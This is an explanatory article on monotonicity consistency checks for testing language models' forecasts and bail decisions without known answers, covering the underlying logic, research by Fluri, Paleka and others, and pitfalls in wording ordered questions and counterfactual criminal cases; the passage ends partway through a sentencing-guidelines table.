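# Monotonicity checks on model judgments in forecasting and legal decisions

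## What a monotonicity check is and what a violation proves

A monotonicity check tests whether a model's answers keep the order that its inputs impose. A tester picks two or more questions that have a clear ranking, asks the model each one separately, and compares the order of the answers with the order of the questions. The tester does not need to know the right answer to any of them. Researchers first ran these checks on conventional machine-learning models, and later on large language models' forecasts and opinions on legal cases.

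Suppose a tester asks a model what the men's 100 metre world record will be in 2028, then asks the same about 2032. The model answers 9.50 seconds for 2028 and 9.55 seconds for 2032. Nobody yet knows either figure, but the two forecasts cannot both come true, because a world record is the fastest recognised time and cannot rise unless officials annul a mark. These answers are invented, but Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, included the question among the forecasting questions they wrote for two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They report that GPT-4's forecasts for some sports records did move in the wrong direction.

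In their legal example, Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether a defendant should get bail. He was a 23-year-old man facing a felony charge of child negligence, with no juvenile charges and one prior conviction. The model's answer was no. When they changed the one prior conviction to two and left the rest of the description alone, the answer became yes. They had built the case from the COMPAS data, records of Florida defendants that the news organisation ProPublica collected to study a commercial risk score.

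### Why nobody can mark the answers

The usual way to test a model is to compare its answers with the correct ones. In forecasting and legal decisions the correct answers are missing, though for different reasons.

Some of the forecasting questions that Fluri and colleagues asked concern the year 2040, and the only direct way to grade those answers is to wait. Even then, a single outcome is weak evidence of how good a forecast was. If a model gives an event a 30% chance and the event happens, the forecast may still have been sensible. Outcomes are mostly useful for grading a forecaster over many questions.

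Bail decisions are hard to check against outcomes because court records can show whether a suspect committed another crime only if the judge released them. If the judge kept the suspect in jail, nobody can find out what the suspect would have done. Even complete records would not settle which decisions were right, since people disagree about what a good bail decision is, especially once they care about fairness as well as accurate prediction. Judges also disagree with one another about the same facts, which is partly why appeal courts exist.

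### From ranked questions to ranked answers

Fluri and colleagues put the idea into a general form. Call the inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, and call their true answers y₁, y₂ and so on. The true answers exist, but nobody knows them. A consistency rule then has two parts: a relation P that a person can verify by looking at the inputs, and a relation Q that must hold among the true answers whenever P holds among the inputs:

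P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(y₁, y₂, …)

For the sprint record, P is "both questions are about the men's 100 metre record, and the second names a later year", and Q is "the second predicted time is no higher than the first". For bail, P is "the second defendant is identical to the first except for an extra conviction", and Q is "if the first should stay in jail, so should the second". In both cases, a person can confirm P in a few seconds without having a view on how fast sprinters will be in 2032 or how strict a court should be.

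Let f be the model, so that f(x₁) is its answer to the first question. The model is consistent with the rule if, for all inputs that satisfy P, its answers satisfy Q. A violation is a set of inputs that satisfies P but for which the model's answers do not satisfy Q.

Monotonicity is one family of such rules. Another, which Fluri and colleagues treat as the simplest, is invariance, under which inputs that mean the same thing should get the same answer. For instance, they tested a chess engine on positions without pawns or castling, where rotating the board by 90 degrees doesn't change who is winning and so shouldn't change the engine's evaluation. A monotonicity check is less strict because it allows the answers to differ by any amount in one direction and rules out only differences in the other.

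### What a single counterexample proves

Suppose both of the model's answers are correct, so that f(x₁) = y₁ and f(x₂) = y₂. Because P holds for the inputs, Q holds for the correct answers y₁ and y₂, and so it also holds for the model's answers, which are the same values. If Q fails for the model's answers, then at least one of them is wrong.

The earlier forecasts of 9.50 for 2028 and 9.55 for 2032 cannot both be right, but the argument doesn't show which is wrong, or whether both are. If the record turns out to be 9.50 in both years, only the first forecast was right. If it is 9.55 in both years, only the second was right. If it is 9.45 and then 9.40, both were wrong.

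For numerical answers, the size of a violation also determines the minimum error, and a larger movement in the wrong direction means a larger minimum. The true 2032 record can't be higher than the true 2028 record, but the forecasts rise by 0.05 seconds, so the two forecasting errors must add up to at least 0.05 seconds. At least one forecast must therefore be wrong by 0.025 seconds or more.

Forecasts in the wrong order cannot come from any single coherent picture of the future, however mistaken. A violation therefore shows more than that at least one answer is wrong, which was a safe bet before the check because nearly every forecast of a sprint record will be off by a hundredth of a second or two. Suppose a forecaster imagines a thousand possible futures and reports the middle value for each year. In every one of those futures, the 2032 record is no higher than the 2028 record, so the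 middle value for 2032 is no higher either. The same is true if the forecaster reports averages for both years. A forecaster can therefore be wrong about sprinting and still pass the check.

Similar reasoning applies to the bail case, where it matters because people dispute the ground truth. A lenient judge might release both the man with one conviction and the man with two, which would make the model's denial the error. A strict judge might hold both, which would make the release the error. As long as a judge's standard never favours the worse record, the model got at least one of the two cases wrong. The tester needs agreement only on the ranking of the two defendants, not on bail policy.

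Even one violation shows that a model cannot be trusted to be right every time. Fluri and colleagues make this claim, but they also say that failures of this kind make any forecast by these models untrustworthy, which does not follow from a violation alone. Whether the model's other answers deserve suspicion depends on how often violations occur, how large they are, and whether chance could explain them. Many language models give varying answers to the same question, and that variation alone may put two answers in the wrong order. One of the answers is still wrong, but the violation may then be weak evidence about what the model would answer on average.

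### Kinds of order

Years have a total order, since one of any two different years is later, but criminal records have only a partial order, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. For example, a man with a felony charge and a clean past is not plainly better or worse placed than a man with a misdemeanour charge and four convictions. A tester can use only the ranked pairs, and so compares a defendant with a copy whose record is worse in some respect and better in none.

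The answers also need an order, which numbers already have. For bail, Fluri and colleagues accepted yes, no and undecided, and treated undecided as more favourable to the defendant than no. A model that refused bail on the original record but was undecided about a worse one therefore violated monotonicity, even though it never recommended release.

A monotonic relation can be increasing or decreasing. The number of people who have ever climbed Mount Everest can only increase over time, while the record time for a sprint decreases. The case for bail gets weaker as the defendant's criminal record gets more serious.

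Monotonicity checks on forecasts and bail decisions use a weak order, which allows equal answers and counts only movement in the wrong direction as a violation. A strict order would also count equal answers as violations, even when the correct answers are equal. For example, the 100 metre record may well be the same in 2032 as in 2028.

Finally, a relation may be hard or soft. A hard relation holds in every possible case, so any violation is an error. A soft relation usually holds, so a violation is a reason for a person to review the judgments. Fluri and colleagues mostly use hard relations. They acknowledge that although every violation they report should be a real mistake, they will miss mistakes that a looser rule would have caught.

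The wording of a question can determine whether the relation is hard or soft. Earlier studies that used the COMPAS data asked whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years. Fluri and colleagues instead asked whether the defendant should be released on bail, because an extra conviction might, past some point, go with a lower chance of reoffending. They thought this unlikely but could not rule it out, so the relation is soft for the prediction question. They considered it plainly unfair and illogical to grant bail because of an extra crime, which makes the bail relation hard, but in a different sense from the sprint record. The sprint record cannot rise by definition, while the bail relation rests on a norm that most people would accept. Someone who found a good exception to that norm could challenge the check as well as the model.

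### Why a model that never changes its answer passes

Since equal answers are allowed, a model can pass every monotonicity check by giving the same answer every time. A forecaster that predicts "9.50 seconds" for every year from now to 2100 passes, as does a bail model that refuses everybody or releases everybody. A model that refuses bail to anyone with more than two prior convictions, and uses no other facts about the case, also passes, though its decisions might be very poor.

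One counterexample proves that a model is inconsistent, but proving that it is consistent would require testing every set of inputs that satisfies P, which is infeasible for most properties. Fluri and colleagues compare this to ordinary software testing, where finding no bugs does not mean that there are none.

### Where the method comes from

Long before language models, software engineers had to test programs without knowing the correct outputs. They use the term "oracle" for a procedure for checking whether a program's output is correct, and many programs have no practical oracle. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed deriving a new input from one the program has already handled, then checking that the two outputs are related as they should be.

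One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to tell whether the route is the shortest. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest distance from a to c must equal the shortest distance from c to a, so the tester runs the program in both directions and compares the results. In another example, the check is one-sided, like a monotonicity check. A program searches an unsorted list for the first occurrence of an item. The tester picks the item at position r and searches for it. The program may return an earlier position, since the same item may occur more than once, but it must not return a later one.

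Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, applied the order relation to models that learn from data. They call a model monotone in a feature if, whenever one input has at least as high a value on that feature as another, the model's output for it is also at least as high. "Strong" monotonicity requires this however the other features change, while "weak" monotonicity requires it only when the other features stay fixed. Both versions allow equal outputs, so the distinction is unrelated to the one between weak and strict orders above. The bail check is close to weak monotonicity because it changes one or two facts about a defendant and keeps the rest.

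Sharma and Wehrheim give a small example about bank loans. Their training data hold five customers, and a longer employment contract never goes with a smaller loan. A decision tree, which is a model made of yes-or-no rules, fits all five customers perfectly but breaks this order on a pair that nobody had labelled. It assigns a high loan to a childless customer with an income of 30,000 dollars and a contract of length 9, but only a medium loan to the same customer with a contract of length 10. To find such pairs in a model whose workings they could not see, Sharma and Wehrheim trained a decision tree to imitate it, used a logic solver to compute violations in the tree, and then tested those pairs on the original model.

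Christakis and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*, extended this to any property that takes several runs of a model to check, and used the COMPAS data for one of their examples. Fluri and colleagues describe that legal experiment as similar to their own, but with simpler models. They applied the approach to language models and to questions whose answers are beyond human knowledge, whereas earlier work had mostly dealt with answers that were expensive to obtain.

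### The other meaning of "monotonic"

Monotonicity means something else in logic. Classical logic is monotonic because a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when one adds more premises. Everyday reasoning often lacks this property. A lawyer who learns that two people signed a contract concludes that it binds them, but withdraws the conclusion on learning that one of them signed at gunpoint. Non-monotonic logics are formal systems for reasoning in which a new fact may overturn an earlier conclusion.

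A model can reason non-monotonically in the logician's sense, withdrawing a conclusion when it learns a new fact, and still pass every monotonicity check. Suppose the tester adds to a defendant's file that an appeal court has quashed his only conviction. If the model then switches from no bail to bail, that is not a violation, because the new fact makes his record better. The check covers only changes whose direction the tester has settled in advance. A model can also move its forecast of the 2032 sprint record up or down from one month to the next as news comes in, because the check compares only forecasts based on the same information.

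## Choosing ordered questions for forecasts, and when the order does not hold

To check a forecaster, a tester needs questions whose ranking is certain before anyone answers them. Most of these rankings come from four families of questions. Three of them, about deadlines, numerical thresholds and nested events, have yes-or-no answers, and the model gives a probability for each question. The fourth, about cumulative quantities such as world records and running totals, has numerical answers. In any family, a small change of wording can remove the ranking, and the model may then be right to give answers that seem to violate it.

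### Deadlines, thresholds and nested events

The simplest pair of questions differs only in the deadline. For example, a model can be asked whether people will land on Mars by the end of 2030, and whether they will by the end of 2035. Any landing that meets the 2030 deadline also meets the 2035 one, so the model should give the 2035 question at least as high a probability.

Thresholds work the same way. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) gives two questions about an epidemic of meningococcal disease in 2025. In one, "epidemic" means more than 15 infections per 100,000 people over two consecutive weeks, and in the other it means more than 10. Any outbreak that passes 15 also passes 10, so the question with the lower threshold should get at least as high a probability. The order reverses when the question is about falling below a figure.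 Fluri and colleagues asked whether the Cavendish banana's share of global exports would fall below 50% by 2035. If a tester added a question about falling below 40%, its probability should be no higher.

Two events are nested if the narrower one cannot happen unless the wider one does. In an example from Fluri and colleagues, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup should give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, because no team can win the tournament without doing so. Some pairs look nested but are not. The party that wins the US presidency often wins the popular vote, but in 2016 the Republicans won the presidency and the Democrats won the popular vote, so neither event implies the other.

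A tester can also change the deadline and the threshold together. "More than 15 per 100,000 by 2027" is narrower than "more than 10 per 100,000 by 2030" because it is stricter on both. But "more than 15 by 2030" and "more than 10 by 2027" cannot be ranked, because the first has a stricter threshold and a looser deadline.

### Why a wider question cannot be less likely

Forecasters say that a question "resolves yes" or "resolves no" when its answer becomes known. Imagine all the ways the future could go. Let A be the set of futures in which the narrower question resolves yes, and let B be the set in which the wider question does. Suppose that every future in A is also in B. Then B consists of A together with any futures that are in B but not in A. These two parts do not overlap, so their probabilities add up:

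P(B) = P(A) + P(B but not A)

A probability cannot be negative, so P(A) is no higher than P(B).

The three families differ only in why A lies inside B. For deadlines, an event that happens before the end of 2030 also happens before the end of 2035. For thresholds, any number greater than 15 is also greater than 10. For the World Cup, A lies inside B because of the tournament's rules. Paleka and colleagues use this relation as one of ten checks on forecasters. Under this "consequence check", if event P implies event Q, the forecast for P should be no higher than the forecast for Q.

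By the equation, the difference between two forecasts is the probability that the event first happens between their dates. A model that gives a Mars landing a 30% chance by 2030 and a 45% chance by 2035 implies a 15% chance that the first landing happens in the five years between. If it instead gives 25% by 2035, it implies a probability of minus 5% for those years, which is impossible.

The proof depends on every future in A also being in B. A tester can check this without mathematics by trying to describe a future in which the narrower question resolves yes and the wider one resolves no. If such a future is possible, the order is not guaranteed, and a model that breaks it has not necessarily made a mistake.

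### An event with a constant 10% chance each year

Suppose an event can happen only once and has a 10% chance of happening each year until it does. The chance that it has not happened after n years is 0.9ⁿ, so the chance that it has happened by the end of year n is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. To happen in year five, it must first fail to happen for four years, so the chance is 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 6.6%.

| Year | Chance of the event by the end of that year | Chance of the event in that year |
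|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 19.0% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 27.1% | 8.1% |
| 4 | 34.4% | 7.3% |
| 5 | 41.0% | 6.6% |

The "by" column rises, as the proof requires, while the "in" column falls. If a model gave 10% for year one and 6.6% for year five, its answers would be consistent for questions about what happens in each year but would violate monotonicity for questions about what happens by the end of each year. For an event that can recur, such as an earthquake, the "in" column could stay at 10% throughout, or rise if the event became more likely over time. So "in" questions about different years have no general order.

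### Changing the deadline and changing the date of asking

Now suppose three years pass without the event. The chance that it happens in the two years left before the end of year five is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. The forecast for the same deadline has fallen from 41% to 19%, and both forecasts were right when the forecaster made them.

The table gives the same figure. At the start, the event had a 13.9% chance of happening in year four or five (41.0% minus 27.1%). After three years without the event, the forecaster can rule out every future in which it happened in those years. The remaining futures had a combined probability of 72.9% at the start, and 13.9 divided by 72.9 is 19%.

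A monotonicity check changes the deadline but keeps the date of asking fixed. If both change, a later deadline can correctly have a lower probability. For example, a forecaster might give an event a 19% chance of happening by the end of year two when asked at the start, but only a 10% chance of happening by the end of year five when asked after four years without it. A tester should therefore state the same current date in every question of a series, especially since a model may otherwise assume that it is still the year in which its training data ended.

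How quickly a forecast should fall as time passes without the event depends on when the event is likely to happen. *Decay Functions*, a blog post about building an AI forecasting bot, compares negotiations over the US debt ceiling with ceasefires. Negotiators have reasons to hold out until the last moment, so months without a deal are only weak evidence that there won't be one. If the chance of a deal before the deadline is 70%, and a tenth of that chance falls in the first eleven months, then after eleven months without a deal the chance is still 63/93, or about 68%. A ceasefire is most likely to collapse early. In the post's example, a 40% chance of collapse within a year might drop to 10% or lower after six quiet months.

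For events that are equally likely at any time, *Decay Functions* recommends reducing the forecast in a straight line, so that it loses three-fifths of its value after three-fifths of the period. In the worked example, this gives about 16% after three years, rather than the correct 19%. The shortcut is close enough for rough forecasts, but a tester who used it to mark a model's updates would count the shortcut's error against the model.

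These falls are expected only if the forecaster learns nothing except that the event has not happened yet. Other news can raise the forecast, so successive forecasts for the same deadline have no required order.

### Records and running totals

Fluri and colleagues wrote 50 questions with numerical answers and asked each one for 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. The questions covered sports records, how many people will have accomplished a feat such as climbing Mount Everest, and how many times an event will have occurred, such as the US Food and Drug Administration approving a new medicine. Paleka and colleagues call this kind of check a variant of the consequence check for numbers and connect it to scope insensitivity, the human tendency to adjust an estimate too little when the size of the outcome changes.

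The proof covers probabilities of events, so it does not apply directly to a numerical forecast. But a tester can turn a running total into threshold questions that the proof does cover, such as whether more than 8,000 people will have climbed Everest by 2028, and the same question for 2032. A coherent forecaster's median (the middle value across the possible futures) and average also keep the order, as with the sprint record.

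The single most likely value, however, can fall even when the total is certain to grow. Suppose that a total has a 60% chance of being 55 in 2028 and a 40% chance of being 50. If it is 50, it will grow to 53 by 2032. If it is 55, it will grow to 60, 65 or 70, each equally likely. The most likely value then falls from 55 in 2028 to 53 in 2032, because 53 has a 40% chance while 60, 65 and 70 have a 20% chance each. The median rises from 55 to 60.

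Fluri and colleagues told the models to give "a single best numerical estimate", which could mean the median, the average or the most likely value. If a tester asks explicitly for the median, this ambiguity can't explain a violation.

### Wordings that remove the order

Errors in deadlines can be harder to notice than the difference between "in" and "by". Paleka and colleagues show a Metaculus forecasting question titled "Will SpaceX land people on Mars before 2030?" Its detailed text counts a landing on or before 31 December 2030, a year later than the title implies. A tester who sorted questions by title would place this one ahead of a question about a landing by 30 June 2030, but a model that followed the detailed text could rightly give the "before 2030" question the higher probability. Paleka and colleagues also show a question about a Russian Moon mission, written by a language model.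 Its title and text give a deadline of 1 January 2030, but the date stored with it is 31 December 2030. The forecasters never saw the stored date, but a tester who sorted questions by it would put this one in the wrong place.

Another common mistake is to treat a level as if it could only rise. Fluri and colleagues, illustrating a different check, use the question of whether over half of the US Senate will be women in 2035. Women could hold 51 of the 100 seats in 2035 and 48 in 2037, so the same question about 2037 could rightly get a lower probability. The order holds if the tester instead asks whether women will have held over half of the seats at any time up to the end of each year. The tester can also pair a level on a date with a peak up to that date, because if women hold over half of the seats on 31 December 2035, they have held over half at some time up to then.

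The same distinction applies to counts. The number of people who have ever climbed Everest cannot fall, but the number of living people who have climbed it can.

Questions about counts also need a starting date. Fluri and colleagues give "How many new medicines will the FDA approve by the year X?" as an example of their questions about total occurrences, but it has no starting date. A model might count from the date of asking, in which case the total can only grow as X gets later. It might instead count only approvals in year X, which could rise or fall from year to year. One count is certain to be at least as large as another only if its period contains the whole of the other's. The period from 2026 to 2030 contains 2027 to 2029 but not 2028 to 2032. Phrases such as "within the next five years" also give periods that don't contain one another if the tester asks on different dates, because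 the start moves along with the end.

#### Conditional questions

A conditional question is about what will happen if something else happens first. Suppose that Argentina has a 30% chance of reaching the semi-final of a tournament, a 20% chance of reaching the final and a 10% chance of winning. Then "Will Argentina win, given that it reaches the final?" should get 10/20, or 50%, while "Will Argentina reach the semi-final?" should get only 30%.

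The test of describing a world misses this exception. Argentina cannot win the final without reaching the semi-final, so the pair looks sound. But the 50% covers only futures in which Argentina reaches the final, while the 30% also covers those in which it does not. Paleka and colleagues handle conditional questions by allowing a third outcome, "None", for when the condition fails.

The proof also applies to two conditional questions if they have the same condition, because both probabilities then cover only the futures in which that condition holds. For example, given that Argentina reaches the final, its chance of winning by two goals cannot be higher than its chance of winning. Questions with different conditions need a separate argument.

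#### Different resolution sources

The resolution source is the publication or body that settles the answer. Two questions with different sources may have no order even if their wording is otherwise identical. World Athletics (2005) announced that it had ratified a women's pole vault record of 4.93 metres by Yelena Isinbayeva, who had already cleared 5.00 metres in a vault still awaiting ratification. On that day, the answer to a question about the record was 4.93 metres if the source was the official list, and at least 5.00 metres if it was competition results. A tester who used competition results for an earlier date and the official list for a later one could make the record appear to go down.

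### When a cumulative quantity goes backwards

Even with a single source, a record can get worse if officials remove a mark from the list. Ben Johnson set a world record of 9.83 seconds for 100 metres in August 1987. *Johnson Stripped of 2 World Track Records* (Los Angeles Times, 1989) reports that athletics' governing body voted in September 1989 to strike out the records of admitted drug users. The change took effect with the list due on 1 January 1990, and the record passed to Carl Lewis, who had run 9.92 seconds in the 1988 Olympic final. The official record was 9.83 at the end of 1988 and 9.92 at the start of 1990, so a forecaster who had predicted both figures correctly would have failed a monotonicity check.

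Tim Montgomery's case turned out differently. In 2002 he ran 9.78 seconds, a hundredth of a second faster than Maurice Greene's record of 9.79, the NZ Herald reported. Asafa Powell then ran 9.77 in June 2005, so he already held the record when the Court of Arbitration for Sport annulled Montgomery's results that December, as the Taipei Times (2005) reported. The annulment therefore changed the record for earlier dates but not the current one. For example, the record as of the end of 2003 was listed as 9.78 before the annulment and should have been listed as 9.79 after it.

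A record is the best mark that officials accept, so it can get worse only if they remove a mark they had accepted.

The count of people who have climbed all fourteen mountains above 8,000 metres fell because researchers applied a stricter standard. Fluri and colleagues used this count as a worked example in their prompt, for the models to imitate when answering other questions. The example starts from "around 44 people" as of 2021, adds two or three a year, and forecasts 67 by 2030.

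In 2022, the chronicler Eberhard Jurgalski and a small team finished a ten-year review of summit photographs. They examined the claims of 52 climbers, according to Abenteuer Berg's *The eight-thousanders shrink list*. They could confirm that only three had stood on the highest point of all fourteen 8000-meter peaks, as Alpinist's *Researchers challenge historical records for 8000 meter peaks* reported. The three did not include Reinhold Messner, long credited as the first person to climb all fourteen. Many of the other climbers had stopped short of the true summit on Manaslu, Dhaulagiri or Annapurna, usually without knowing it.

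The revised count has since grown, reaching 39 by April 2026 (Deseret News, 2026). Part of the growth came from climbers who went back to correct earlier climbs, as 23 of the 39 had done. The count is still below the 44 in the prompt. A forecaster who predicted in 2021 that it would be 39 in 2026 would have seemed to be making an elementary mistake, but would have matched the revised list.

A speed record on the same mountains also got worse. According to Guinness World Records' *Reclassifying the 8000ers*, Nirmal Purja's time for climbing all fourteen was announced as 189 days in 2019. Two of his climbs did not count under the new rule, and after he repeated them his time became 2 years and 168 days. Kristin Harila and Tenjen Lama Sherpa later cut the record to 92 days.

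The new standard is disputed. The UIAA, the international mountaineering federation, called it unfair and unreasonable to say that Messner had not completed all fourteen climbs. According to Alpinist, the researchers also make an exception for Kangchenjunga, where they accept climbers who stop just below the top out of respect for local religious beliefs. A question about this count therefore needs to specify which list will settle it.

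The number of people who have actually stood on all fourteen summits cannot fall, but the published count can fall if a chronicler stops accepting some of the climbs, so the order is guaranteed only for the actual number.

#### Restoring the order, or measuring the exception

A tester can make such a relation strict again by using one list for every date. For the sprint, the question could be "According to the official list on 1 January 2041, what was the men's 100 metre record at the end of 2028?" The tester then changes only the year 2028. Every answer comes from the same set of accepted marks, so the record cannot rise from one year to a later one. The tester could also ask for the fastest time that officials will have ratified by each date, including any marks they later annul.

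If the tester keeps the simpler wording, it is still possible to limit how much the exception can excuse. Let A and B again be the sets of futures in which the two questions resolve yes, but suppose now that A is not entirely inside B. Then:

P(A) ≤ P(B) + P(A but not B)

The forecast for A can exceed the forecast for B by no more than the probability of the exception, where A is true and B is false. For example, A could be that the official 100-metre record is 9.50 seconds or faster at the end of 2028, and B that it is 9.50 seconds or faster at the end of 2032. If there is a 2% chance that officials annul such a record between those dates, the 2028 forecast can be at most 2 percentage points higher. A model that gives 30% for 2028 and 20% for 2032 is consistent only if it also gives at least a 10% chance of an annulment. The tester can ask the model for that probability directly.

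### Testing a series before using it

Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o screen the pairs of questions for their consequence check, using a version of the world-describing test. They told it to reject a pair if the implication needed any additional assumption. One faulty pair in their instructions concerns the year 2050: "at least half of the world's population lives in Asia" and "Asia has at least 3 billion residents". The first statement implies the second if the world has 8 billion people, because half would be 4 billion. If the world has 5 billion people, Asia could have half of them and only 2.5 billion residents. Replacing "at least 3 billion residents" with "at least 40% of the world's population" repairs the pair, because the implication no longer depends on the size of the world's population.

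They also told GPT-4o to reject a pair if the supposedly wider question is only vaguer. An epidemic that infects 15 per 100,000 people may or may not count as one that infects "a large number of people", depending on what "large" means.

Exceptions are easy to miss. A computer on a closed office network can receive emails from a server in the same building, but Paleka and colleagues include among their valid examples the claim that a computer must be connected to the internet to receive emails.

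For a longer series, the tester applies the test to each question and the next one. If the first implies the second and the second implies the third, then the first also implies the third. Take this series:

- Will SpaceX land a living person on Mars by 31 December 2030?
- Will SpaceX land a living person on Mars by 31 December 2035?
- Will SpaceX land a living person on Mars by 31 December 2040?

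To break the order, a landing would have to happen by the end of 2030 but not by the end of 2035, which is impossible. The resolutions could still break the order, but only if SpaceX announced a landing and withdrew the claim after the 2030 question had resolved yes. The tester can prevent this by resolving all three questions from the evidence available on a single date after 2040.

The following series looks similar, but is faulty:

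- Will the FDA approve more than 60 new medicines in 2029?
- Will the FDA approve more than 60 new medicines in 2030?
- Will the FDA approve more than 60 new medicines in 2031?

It is easy to describe a world that breaks the order. The FDA approves 65 new medicines in 2029 and 50 in 2030, so the 2029 question resolves yes and the 2030 question resolves no. Replacing "in" with "by" would not be enough, because the questions would still have no starting date. A sound version fixes the start and moves only the end:

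- Will the FDA approve more than 150 new medicines between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2029?
- Will the FDA approve more than 150 new medicines between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2030?
- Will the FDA approve more than 150 new medicines between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2031?

The tester also adds a rule that an approval still counts if the FDA later withdraws it. Otherwise, the total could pass 150 in 2029 and drop back below it in 2030. The rule keeps the total from falling, so the order always holds. The tester raises the threshold from 60 to 150 because 60 approvals would be much easier to reach over three or more years than in one. At 60, a model could answer 99% to all three questions and pass without revealing much.

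## Deciding when one criminal case is worse than another

A tester can rank two forecasting questions by checking whether one event includes the other. Criminal cases have no such logical connection, so their ranking depends on the facts and on agreement about which facts count against a defendant. The safest rule is dominance, under which one case is worse than another if it is worse in at least one respect and better in none.

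### Three defendants and two usable pairs

Suppose that three men of the same age ask for bail:

| Defendant | Prior convictions | Current charge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Misdemeanour |
| B | 3 | Misdemeanour |
| C | 1 | Felony |

Suppose defendants A and B face the same charge, but B has two more convictions. Defendant C has the same record as A but faces a more serious charge. B and C are each worse than A, but dominance does not rank them against each other, because B has the longer record and C faces the more serious charge. The tester can therefore compare A with B and A with C, but not B with C. A model that refuses to release A but releases B or C commits a violation. Releasing B but not C, or the reverse, is not itself a violation, because it depends on how the model weighs records against charges.

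Adding a defendant D, with three convictions and a felony charge, gives the tester three more pairs to check, because D's case is worse than those of A, B and C. Five of the six pairs now have an order.

In symbols, write each case as a list of numbers in which a higher number is always worse. With 0 for a misdemeanour and 1 for a felony, A is (1, 0), B is (3, 0) and C is (1, 1). Case y is worse than case x if:

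yᵢ ≥ xᵢ for every fact i, and yᵢ > xᵢ for at least one

The model must then treat y no more favourably than x. The tester never has to decide how many convictions are as bad as one felony charge.

### Why testers alter cases instead of comparing real ones

Dominance ranks few pairs of real defendants. If a case has k independent facts that never tie, the chance that one of two random cases is worse on all of them is 2/2ᵏ. This is half of all pairs for two facts, an eighth for four, and about one in 500 for ten. Real facts do tie, and some tend to occur together, so the true share is higher, but it still falls as the descriptions include more facts.

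Comparing average release rates doesn't solve the problem, because defendants with different records may also face different charges. Suppose a model releases everyone on a misdemeanour charge, refuses everyone on a felony charge, and ignores prior convictions. Of 100 defendants with one conviction, 80 face felony charges, so the model releases 20. Of 100 defendants with three convictions, 30 face felony charges, so it releases 70. The averages suggest that a longer record helps a defendant, although an extra conviction wouldn't change the model's decision for anyone.

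Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints* (Wang and Gupta, 2020) uses it to show that a model can follow an order for every individual and still produce group averages that break that order. A model with equal group averages can also contain individual violations of any size.

Their own definition therefore holds all other facts fixed, as Sharma and Wehrheim's weak monotonicity does. A tester can do the same by creating a counterfactual case, which is a copy of a real case with only one or two facts changed.

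### How the bail study built its variants

Fluri and colleagues took 1,560 suspects from the COMPAS data and made ten counterfactual cases for each, five with a milder record and five with a harsher one. For each variant they picked one or two of these facts at random:

- the current charge, which they switched between a misdemeanour and a felony
- the number of prior crimes
- the number of juvenile misdemeanour charges
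- the number of juvenile felony charges

To create a harsher variant of a case, the researchers made every chosen fact slightly worse, and for a milder variant they made every chosen fact slightly better. When they changed two facts, both had to move in the same direction, because a suspect with one more conviction but one fewer juvenile charge could not have been ranked against the original.

They kept the demographic facts fixed. This is sensible for age, for example, because people disagree about which way it should count. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Annotated 2025 Chapter 4* (2025), part of the guidelines that federal judges consult, lists age among the facts that correlate highly with reoffending, but the Commission left it out of the criminal history score for policy reasons. Being young tends to raise the predicted risk, but Wang and Gupta point out that many societies expect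 a juvenile's penalty to be no heavier than an adult's for the same crime.

The design gives 15,600 pairs of an original and a variant, ten for each suspect. Every harsher variant is also worse than every milder one, which gives another 25 ranked pairs per suspect. These extra pairs cannot reveal inconsistent decisions about a suspect if the first ten showed none. If the model refuses to release the suspect in a milder variant but releases the suspect in a harsher one, any decision on the original will conflict with at least one of those two.

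Comparing harsher variants with one another can reveal violations that comparing them only with the original case misses. Suppose the model releases the original suspect, refuses to release him if he has one extra conviction, and releases him if he has the extra conviction and a felony charge. Both variants pass when compared with the original, because neither gets a more lenient decision. But the model violates monotonicity by treating the second variant more leniently than the first, even though the second is the worse case.

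### Changes that do not clearly make a case worse

The prompt in the bail study describes the charge in one sentence and classifies it as a felony or a misdemeanour in another. If a tester changed only the classification, the prompt might call a murder a misdemeanour or a trivial offence a felony. The model could reasonably follow either sentence, and the tester would no longer know which case was worse. A felony label can also suggest a criminal record, because some laws make petty theft a felony for people with earlier theft convictions. The label would then contradict a description of a suspect with no prior crimes.

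Changing the whole charge avoids the contradiction, as long as the label changes with it. Fluri and colleagues give the example of replacing a murder charge with one for a small theft, and nobody would dispute that murder is worse. Other swaps are less obvious, since many people would think a misdemeanour charge for hitting a partner is worse than a felony charge for possessing drugs. A tester can avoid this dispute by using two grades of the same offence, such as stealing $200 and stealing $20,000, and checking that each label fits the local law.

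Counts of convictions are also ambiguous, because the prompt gives the number of prior crimes but not what they were. A model might imagine two robberies in one case and three shoplifting offences in the other. The federal guidelines avoid this by scoring past sentences. A prison sentence of more than thirteen months adds three points and a minor sentence usually adds one, so two long prison terms (six points) outweigh three sentences of probation (three points). To make the order certain, a tester can list the convictions and give the worse defendant all of the other's convictions plus at least one more.

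Juvenile charges raise a similar problem. If a model counts juvenile crimes among the "prior crimes", adding a juvenile felony while keeping the total at two may suggest that the suspect committed one of the two as a child rather than an adult. Some readers would find that record milder.

Finally, a case cannot be made milder on any of the four facts if the suspect is charged with a misdemeanour and has a clean record. A program that tries to remove a conviction from such a record will produce either an identical copy, which does not test the ordering of cases, or an invalid record with a negative number of convictions.

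### Money, drugs, injury and fault

Many other facts clearly make a case more or less serious, and the federal sentencing guidelines grade several of them. Each offence gets a level from 1 to 43, and a higher level means a longer recommended sentence. The examples below for loss, drugs and injury come from the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), and the manslaughter levels from its *Guidelines Manual* (2025).

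| Fact | Grades, from milder to harsher | Offence level |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from theft or fraud | More than $9,000; $20,000; $55,000 | Adds 2; 4; 6 |
| Weight of cocaine | 5–15 kg; 15–50 kg; 50–150 kg | 30; 32; 34 |
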